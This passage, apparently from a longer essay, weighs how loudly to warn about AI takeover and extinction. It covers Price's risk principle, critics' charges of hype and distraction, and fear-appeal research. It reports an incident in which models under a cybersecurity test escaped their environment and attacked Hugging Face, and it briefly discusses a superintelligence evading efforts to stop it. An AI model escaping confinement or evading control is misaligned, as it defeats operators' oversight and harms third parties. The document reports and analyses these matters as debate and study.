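The history of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, seems to fit the logjam theory better. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour called his silence the "loudest" in the field. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026, days after Coxon's warning, Christiano said publicly that "most people could die". But he also said that he *now* saw a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term, so he may have spoken up because his view had changed. Blunt speakers could instead make moderates less welcome, which researchers on social movements study as the radical flank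 effect.

### Price's principle: the bigger the bang, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) wrote *Big bang, low bar* in reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument works even for people who think extinction is unlikely. Emergency rooms already follow the same principle when they treat many people who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be much worse.

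His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. If AI could cause extinction, about eight billion lives are at stake. Risks of such different sizes can be compared by their expected number of deaths, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

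| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |

The figure of eight million deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions, and AI causes no extinction in 999 of every 1,000 of them. Even so, someone who is 99.9 per cent sure the warnings are wrong has a strong reason to want them investigated, because research that cut the 0.1 per cent chance in half would save four million lives in expectation.

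The last row uses a ceiling that Price takes from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, because airlines make millions of flights a year and humanity can go extinct only once. But the experts' median of 5 per cent is 500,000 times that ceiling, so the conclusion would hold even if the comparison were very inaccurate.

Price infers that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Albergotti, for example, concluded that the outcome in Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "probably very unlikely". He may be right, but by Price's principle he would have to show that it is unlikely enough to set aside.

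The principle gives people a reason to investigate a risk and take precautions in proportion to it. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require certainty, and it gives people no reason to sound certain or add vivid detail. It also can't settle by itself whether governments should halt AI development, because a halt has downsides too. MIRI itself says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

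### Would any terrible story qualify?

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if you refuse. If you put the chance that he can do it at one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths is a thousand, so judging the threat by expected deaths alone means you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can threaten more people. Judging warnings this way is a mistake because it rewards whoever invents the biggest catastrophe.

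The same problem arises without magic. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, which for a crew of seven is 0.07 expected deaths per launch. If concern depended only on expected deaths, a 1 in 114 billion chance of AI causing extinction would deserve as much concern as a shuttle launch. Nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason tolerably about chances of 1 in 10,000 but only confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion.

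Price accepts the objection in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the chances that experts give are "very far from tiny". For new risks, he would also give weight to the expertise of the people raising them. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that societies routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks without anyone calling this a Pascal's mugging. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5 to 10 per cent. Unlike the mugger's bare threat, the case for AI risk includes a mechanism that critics can attack, and researchers have run experiments on some of its parts.

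A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that even if the overall danger is large, the chance that any one person will avert it may be tiny. This matters much more to someone choosing a career than to a government, which can require every company in its territory to test its systems.

The defenders' answer succeeds against the mugger, but it makes their argument depend on the estimates. The 5 per cent median is only a summary of opinions. A listener who doesn't trust the experts has little reason to accept their number, and Price's principle can't be applied without some such number. Anyone who relies on the principle therefore has a strong reason to protect the experts' credibility, including from exaggeration by their own side.

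### Stark claims and embellished ones

Most people who hold this view defend stark claims, but few defend embellished ones. Soares says that by courage he means the content of a warning, not its tone, and that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash. The book dramatises a scenario in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. But on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that every detail in such a story is another chance to be wrong. They say they set it in the near future because that was easier to write, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They included the story because some people find a danger more real when they can picture one path to it. A scenario presented with these caveats isn't sensational. The video makers AI in Context, who retold the story in a 40-minute film, published a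 list of what they had changed.

The certainty of the book's conclusion is harder to defend. The book argues that the outcome is predictable because almost every path leads to it. This kind of reasoning is sound, in the same way that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without predicting the moves, but it works only if almost every path really does end in disaster. The book argues at length that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely have goals that destroy us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, says that the conclusion also rests on two further premises that the book barely defends. Readers who agree with the review can accept that the risk is serious and still think that the title claims too much.

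Online, it is harder to keep stark warnings from becoming embellished. ControlAI advises other campaigners to "Just tell the truth!", yet one video from its work with creators is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz has moved from covering AI news to telling stories, some of them about how a superhuman AI might take over, because stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Of the arguments for stark warnings, only the need for attention could also excuse exaggeration. The argument from candour rules it out and Price's principle gives no reason for it, so a campaigner who accepts those two arguments will sometimes have to settle for a duller title and fewer views.

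## The view that takeover warnings distract and advertise

People who debate how loudly to warn of an AI takeover mostly agree that the risk is real. Other critics consider the claim that AI could cause extinction sensational in itself. They think a professor who calmly puts the chance at one in ten misleads the public as much as a film does.

The editors of the journal *Nature* took this position in June 2023, in the editorial that provoked Huw Price's argument about catastrophic risks. They told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other, which brought AI companies investment and weakened calls for regulation.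 They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), at Oxford, had already urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They wrote that these harms are the real threat, and that companies talk about extinction to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

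Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 revived the argument. Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, called the warnings a sales pitch. Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug, compared the people who make them to boys crying wolf.

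These critics often treat three claims as one: that the warnings lack evidence, that they draw attention from harms AI already causes, and that they help AI companies. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a warning could be well supported and still help sell products, or it might lack evidence without distracting anyone.

### Do the warnings lack evidence?

Jones asked what evidence supported Coxon's warning and answered "None." When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent hacking incident at OpenAI. Ball objected that anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent also seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

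The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more general objection, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out step by step. He holds that claims nobody can test are closer to religion than to science. He also finds the extinction argument contradictory, because the AI in it is clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could make it go wrong.

There is no contradiction, because a system's ability is separate from its goals. A gifted accountant, for example, can still commit fraud. Andreessen's point about testing is half right, since people's continued survival can't refute the claim that AI may one day kill everyone. But researchers can test steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems break out of their confines.

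Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that in July 2026, models undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was not designed to show this behavior. The immediate damage was limited. Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed OpenAI's poor security. Its engineers had turned off safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the models a route to the internet, and they could have switched the models off at any time if they had been paying attention.

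If Mitchell is right, the incident falls short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control would have been easy. But her explanation isn't very reassuring, because operators make mistakes and stop paying attention, and a more capable system would have more ways to exploit that. The incident is evidence that AI systems can escape confinement without anyone intending it, but it is very little evidence about whether the chance of extinction within ten years is 10 per cent. Critics who object to that number therefore have a much stronger case than critics who say there is no evidence at all.

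Jones objects mainly to the numbers. He calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and mentions rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. That puts him closer to Gary Marcus, who fears a loss of control but not extinction, than to Andreessen.

Hanna and Bender criticize the quality of AI companies' research, complaining that the companies publish results nobody can reproduce, withhold details as trade secrets and use tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. They cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, could solve problems that were not in its training data. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI would not disclose the data. The complaint about secrecy is still valid, but the alarm of the Royal Society mathematicians suggests that their comparison of chatbots to the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling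 toy, is outdated.

Other sceptics accept that a dangerous AI is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda and colleagues describe one version of this argument, in which a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips until machines ran the whole economy, giving society many chances to intervene. They reply that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get round later attempts to stop it, so the best time to intervene is before anyone builds it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the argument is "don't build one." He meant to reassure his readers, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same thing.

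### Do they distract from present harms?

Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball cites, says warnings about extinction may create a smokescreen for real dangers, intentionally or not. Bender thinks companies create it deliberately. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes them as saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

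Price and Connelly answer that people can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and front pages have limited space. Their better reply is that the risks are connected. If apps designed to be addictive are worsening people's mental health, for instance, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

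Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organisations that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding while talk of extinction grew. The newspaper counts from 2022 to 2024 are consistent with this finding, since stories about societal risks far outnumbered those about existential ones.

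Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. A bigger weakness is that none of this evidence shows how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers have run some survey experiments, which allow that comparison. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there are trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a takeover, and money spent on one problem isn't available for the other.

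Ball describes another kind of distraction, which can happen even when time and money aren't scarce. A story about a rebellious machine can excuse the people who built it. Many news reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal, although the engineers had left it a way out. An outside report commissioned by OpenAI described AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", and the linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that the report did not treat the company as the party in charge, with standards to meet. The risk of excusing developers is a good reason to say who built the system and who failed to contain it, but not to keep quiet about takeover. A warning can put the responsibility on developers by saying they should have to prove they can stop their systems.

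### How a warning can work as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* to describe criticism that believes a company's boasts and turns them from promises into threats. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at getting people to buy things. Critics who warn that Meta has a mind-control ray are accepting that boast and repeating it to a larger audience. They would do better to ask whether the technology works. VICE later applied Vinsel's idea to predictions of AI doom.

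Jones uses the word differently, for technology companies that exaggerate their self-criticism as a form of advertising. Vinsel applies it to critics who sincerely believe what they were told in an advertisement. Evidence that someone is sincere therefore answers Jones's charge but not Vinsel's.

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies need to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify their enormous valuations, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end humanity. Customers may dismiss the extinction warning but still come away thinking that AI is powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks such warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can also be real.

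This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the early part of that boom, when investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year: ChatGPT's success attracted investors and also made people worry. Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If executives thought extinction warnings helped sell chatbots, they would presumably put them in their commercials. The warnings might still impress investors. A direct test would describe the same company to two groups of investors, include an extinction warning for only one group, and compare how much each would pay for its shares.

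Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. But the power to destroy humanity makes an AI system seem capable, whereas causing lung cancer doesn't make a cigarette seem any better.

A sales motive affects how much listeners can learn from the fact that someone gave a warning, but it does not show that the warning is false. Suppose a company that is about to sell shares would warn of extinction 80% of the time, whether or not its leaders believed in the danger. Listeners then learn nothing about the leaders' beliefs from the warning. Now suppose a researcher who would lose money by speaking out would do so 20% of the time if she believed in the danger, but only 2% of the time if she didn't. A listener who began with even odds on her sincerity should move to ten to one after hearing her warning, because she is ten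 times as likely to give it if she believes it. She could still be sincere and wrong, so the listener has to examine her reasons.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists people whose concern about AI is hard to attribute to commercial motives. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google before he began campaigning. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics without ties to companies, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Commercial motives can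 also favour reassurance. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Alexander gives strong evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't rule out a less cynical link between the fear and the industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Amodei was worried about an AI arms race in 2017 and later co-founded one of the companies in it.

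Ball's objection also stands, because he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. Like Marcus, he asks why people who build AI should count as experts on the fate of humanity. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", she could only say "Wow. Oh my god." A survey of AI researchers can't settle whether they should count as experts, since most of those surveyed have the same kind of expertise. But the same doubt applies to confident dismissals. Price and Connelly pointed out that *Nature*'s editors had no comparable body of experts to show that the danger was negligible.

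Companies might also warn of danger to obtain rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow (regulatory capture). Jones suspects this, and Alexander calls it the most popular version of the story. The political evidence is mixed. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network which holds that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Anthropic, by contrast, has pushed for regulation. The accusation is therefore worth checking one bill at a time, by asking who would bear the costs and who would be exempt.

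### Accusations of conspiracy

Some critics go further and compare belief in superintelligence to a conspiracy theory, as Heaven (2025) does in the *MIT Technology Review* article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion who appears in Heaven's article and sees "magical thinking" in the popular idea of AGI. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes the milder criticism that vague theory and opportunism have encouraged AI researchers to make bold predictions since the field began.

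The comparison fits believers who keep pushing back their predicted date for superintelligence without losing confidence. But most people who expect superintelligence argue for it openly and don't blame a secret group, so failed religious prophecy is a closer match. Even a close match wouldn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Each side also accuses the other of plotting. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges that effective altruists worked through political committees, charities and research groups in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of them give priority to AI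 risk.

Good evidence for either plot would be hidden payments for public statements, or private messages in which people admitted they didn't believe their own warnings. Shared donors, friendships and a publicity plan are not enough, because almost every political campaign has them.

Both sides spend heavily on politics. According to Gage, super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had spent $44.4 million on the side of AI safety and AI populism by 6 November 2026, against $27.9 million on the side of the "Tech Right". Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Innovation Council Action, another group opposed to heavy regulation, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. Each side can truthfully say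 that very rich people fund the other, but that doesn't show that either is insincere.

Coxon's resignation appears in both alleged plots, but he can hardly have been both advertising Anthropic and infiltrating it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked into his background in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) and concluded that he had feared AI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic and that an organised network had helped to publicise his exit. If so, people who took him for an ordinary programmer shocked by what he saw at work got the wrong impression, and his warning is weaker as inside testimony. But Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt, and a committed opponent of the AI race would be an odd person to choose to promote it.

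In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replies that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", a covert campaign of manipulation. He concedes that groups warning about AI are well funded too and deserve scepticism. His own suspicions also deserve scepticism. He says some hostile tabloid stories look as if someone may have planted them, but journalists may simply have wanted to write them.

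## Do frightening messages persuade? Evidence from health and climate

All three views depend on claims about how people react to alarm, but their proponents seldom offer measurements. Psychologists have studied such reactions for more than sixty years, mostly using warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving, and more recently climate change. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to move people towards a recommended response. The research tests whether frightened people accept a message or turn away from it. Most of it doesn't test exaggeration, since a fear appeal can be accurate.

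### How people respond to a threat

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why a warning persuades some people and puts others off. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes the model. Suppose a smoker reads a leaflet about lung cancer. She judges the threat by how bad the disease would be and how likely she is to get it. If the threat seems trivial or remote, she has no reason to read on. If it worries her, she judges her efficacy, that is, whether giving up smoking would protect her and whether she could manage it.

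Her response depends on the balance between the threat and her efficacy. If she thinks she can quit and that quitting would work, she tries to control the danger, so she accepts the message and plans to stop. If either seems hopeless, she tries to control her fear instead. She might avoid the subject, push it out of her mind or tell herself that doctors will find a cure. She might also decide that the leaflet exaggerates.

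A reader who dismisses a leaflet as exaggerated because it is frightening looks just like one who never found it credible. If the model is right, some people dismiss a warning about AI as science fiction because it frightened them and gave them nothing to do, while others find it implausible. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by adding a workable remedy to the warning without changing its evidence. The frightened people should then become less dismissive, while the others should remain as doubtful as before.

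The model has a mixed record. Moussaoui and colleagues tested it with a Red Cross online course on preventing illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes. Their 230 participants, in Mexico and Chile, all had at least one unhealthy habit. Some watched only videos about the dangers, and the rest also received practical advice, such as how to do squats or measure a serving of vegetables. The advice made no significant difference to people's intentions or defensive reactions. People who felt more capable were more likely to deny the danger, the opposite of what the model predicts. But this is weak evidence against the model, because the questions about denial were unreliable and the groups were small. Each had only 67 to 84 people, and a study needs about 400 per group to have a good chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2).

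Even when a warning irritates people, it may not be much less effective. In a four-country study that Moussaoui and colleagues cite, smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette warning labels were slightly more likely to try to quit.

### The largest review of fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, was then the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals. It pooled 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message while another saw a milder one, a neutral one or nothing. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Frightening messages moved people towards the message's recommendation by an average of *d* = 0.29, which means that the average person who saw one ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

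Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that a response works or that they can carry it out. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Fear appeals also worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than when they asked for a lasting habit, such as exercise (0.21).

Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. In Wong and Cappella's study of smokers, a frightening message had almost no effect on intention to quit when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller study of exercise, the largest effect (1.42) was among people who received no efficacy statement.

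Tannenbaum and colleagues also concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. They grouped the samples by message, recommended action and audience, and found no category in which fear reliably did harm on average. Some individual experiments did backfire. In 1974, Smart and Fejer found that frightening messages about marijuana had slightly negative effects on both users (−0.17) and non-users (−0.05), while messages about a fictional drug had a very large effect in the intended direction (1.66). A plausible explanation is that people resist warnings about things they think they already understand, but rely on a warning when they know nothing else about the subject. It's hard to say which case AI takeover resembles, because nobody has lived through one, but many people use a chatbot every day and have formed their own opinion of it.

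### When more fear stops helping

The average of 0.29 comes mostly from comparing a frightening message with a mild one or with no message. The dispute over lurid AI stories is about whether a very frightening message persuades people more than a moderately frightening one. Some psychologists expect persuasion to keep rising with fear, while others expect it to rise and then fall, because very frightening messages make people avoid or attack the message. Researchers need at least three levels of fear within one experiment to test this, since different teams may label the same message "mild" or "moderate".

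Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that met this condition. On average, the most frightening message worked about as well as the moderate one (*d* = −0.05). They inferred that, beyond some level, more fear may make a message neither more nor less effective.

The evidence that extra fear is harmless is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for the effect of moving from moderate to extreme fear runs from −0.34 to 0.24. An effect at the low end would cancel the average benefit of a fear appeal, and one at the high end would almost double it. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the full review checked how frightened people felt, so some of the messages classed as most frightening may not have been much scarier than the moderate ones.

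Pictures and video did not clearly help either. Messages that used them had an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.36 for text, and the difference could be due to chance.

These results bear on campaigners such as Drew Spartz, who reached far more people by swapping "blackmail" for "murder" in a video's title. The results give no reason to think the scarier title made the video more persuasive to each viewer. But if the video was no less persuasive, he still gained from the larger audience.

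### Why a stricter review disagreed

Two years before that review, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a much more cautious conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. For example, such an experiment might compare four leaflets about house fires. Two would describe a fire mildly and two in frightening detail, and one of each pair would also explain how to fit a smoke alarm. The researchers would then count how many households in each group had fitted one.

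Only six studies met this standard. Across them, greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). In the leaflet study, that would mean the frightening description helped only the households that also received instructions. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. One of them later wrote on the blog Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews' criteria for including studies had not been rigorous enough.

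| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| What the experiments had to vary | The amount of fear in the message | Threat and efficacy, in every combination |
| What they had to measure | Attitudes, intentions or behaviour | Behaviour |
| Effect of fear with efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Effect of fear without efficacy | 0.21 | None found |

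The reviews disagree mainly about frightening messages without efficacy information, and much of the disagreement comes from their rules for which studies to include. A leaflet can more easily make someone intend to fit a smoke alarm than get them to fit one, so a review that counts intentions will tend to find larger effects than one that counts only behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed behaviour separately and found broadly similar results. But when messages stressed only how bad the harm would be, the effect on behaviour was not clearly above zero (the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42).

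The reviews also mean different things by a lack of efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether the message contained an efficacy statement, but a smoker who reads a message without one usually knows already that quitting would help, so her efficacy may still be high. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that deliberately compared high and low efficacy. Both results could therefore be correct if fear persuades people who already know what to do but not people who don't.

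The larger review is better evidence of how a typical health warning affects people's stated views. The smaller one is closer to the situation of someone who hears about an AI takeover and has no idea how to respond, but it covers only six studies, so a few new experiments could overturn its findings.

Later research on vaccines also suggests that "no identified circumstances" was too strong. Limbu and Huhmann (2024) reviewed 54 studies in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*. Of the 38 that measured people's intention to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear appeals raised it significantly, and four found a negligible or negative effect. In one of those four, Chinese adults who saw frightening posters about COVID-19 were less willing to be vaccinated than those who saw posters without the frightening content. Fear appeals raised intentions in 82 per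 cent of the studies from non-Western countries, compared with 35 per cent of those from Western countries.

Counting significant results like this has a serious flaw, because a small study that misses a real effect counts the same as one showing that there was none. Many of the vaccine studies also compared a message about the harm of refusing a vaccine with one about the benefits of accepting it, whereas the earlier reviews mainly compared frightening messages with milder ones or with no message. Even so, a campaigner in a Western country has less reason for confidence in frightening messages than the overall average of 0.29 suggests.

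### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate campaigns are a closer comparison for warnings about AI takeover than health campaigns are. Health campaigns usually ask people to protect themselves or their families, while climate campaigns ask for action that helps only if many other people act too.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of these or to a comparison passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate post on social media. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted, one for each page of numbers they searched for particular combinations.

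One of the 11 was deliberately gloomy. It said climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Members of the research team summarised the gloomy text's average effects in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024).

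| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Best result from any message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No effect on average | 2.3 per cent higher, from making the danger feel closer to home |
| Support for climate policies | No effect on average | 2.6 per cent higher, from writing a letter to someone in the future |
| Willingness to share a post | 12.1 per cent higher | The gloomy message did best |
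| Trees planted | Fewer trees | No message raised planting |

The rise in sharing was much larger than any message's effect on belief or policy support, and it extended to people who mostly did not believe in climate change. This supports campaigners who say that alarm spreads. But the post people agreed to share was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, with nothing frightening in it. The gloomy message made people more willing to share practical advice, though the result doesn't show whether they would have shared that message itself.

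Among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, the gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policies, an effect that the average for policy support does not show. This finding is less secure than the averages because Vlasceanu and colleagues had not asked about belief beforehand and had to estimate it from later answers. It still matters for AI because people who warn of a takeover often want to reach listeners who are not yet convinced.

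Critics of gloomy messages are most likely to quote the drop in tree planting. In the Resilience article, the team says it shows that critics "are right to worry" about demoralising the public into inaction. The study supports that conclusion less strongly than the article suggests. A cheerful appeal to work together also reduced planting, as did the letter to the future, which raised policy support more than any other message. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have had less patience left for searching pages of numbers. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

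Spampatti and Doell (2025) provide another reason to doubt that the gloomy message made people feel helpless. In *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, they analysed responses from the 5,167 people who had read it. Those who reported more anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt tended to score higher on every climate-friendly outcome, including behaviour. Low scores were associated more with indifference than with helplessness. This analysis had no comparison group, so it can't show that the emotions caused the action. People who already cared about the climate may have been both more upset and more willing to plant trees.

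The study also gives a reason to distrust confident predictions about the effects of messages, including predictions made by AI campaigners and their critics. In a linked experiment, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results, but neither group could accurately predict how the messages would affect behaviour. They did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would work.

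### Letters from the future

A dramatised AI scenario, unlike a gloomy list of facts, invites the audience to imagine living through the events. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of storytelling in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They randomly assigned American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050, one after weak action and one after strong action. Some parents read a plain policy report. Others read a letter with the same content, written by AI in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child. The letter from the child used the child's real name and a picture the parent had chosen.

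Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on their support for a package of climate policies, with differences of 0.01 and 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. When parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, donations were three to four percentage points higher after the letters, a difference small enough to be chance. Letters from parents' own children had no more effect than letters from a stranger.

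The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating, but it fits Witte's model because people who think success is unlikely have less reason to act. A writer who describes an AI catastrophe vividly and then adds a hopeful ending might also make that ending seem less likely.

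The main analysis covered the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures. There were 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups, which suggests that more people gave up on the letters. If the parents who persisted were keener, the analysis should have overstated the letters' effect, yet the letters still had no measurable effect on policy support. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a story persuades better, or worse, than a report with the same content.

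### What carries over to AI takeover

A smoker who accepts a warning about smoking can quit, but someone who accepts a warning about AI takeover can do much less unless they run a government or an AI company. Almost anyone can email a lawmaker, as ControlAI asks its subscribers to do, but few people can be confident that it will change anything. Witte's model implies that many people in this position will deal with their fear by dismissing the warning.

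Campaigners can address this by building people's faith in what they might achieve together. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans in *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*. The most consistently effective one stressed that collective action works and that taking part feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. In the 63-country study, a message about how international action had helped to restore the ozone layer raised support for climate policies among people who already had at least a modest belief in climate change. An AI warning could similarly describe a danger that governments have controlled, and then ask for one specific act.

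A warning that treats disaster as inevitable removes this kind of hope. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is alarming, but it implies a remedy, which is not to build it. The conspiratorial claim that an AI has already escaped and that governments are hiding the evidence leaves the listener with almost nothing useful to do.

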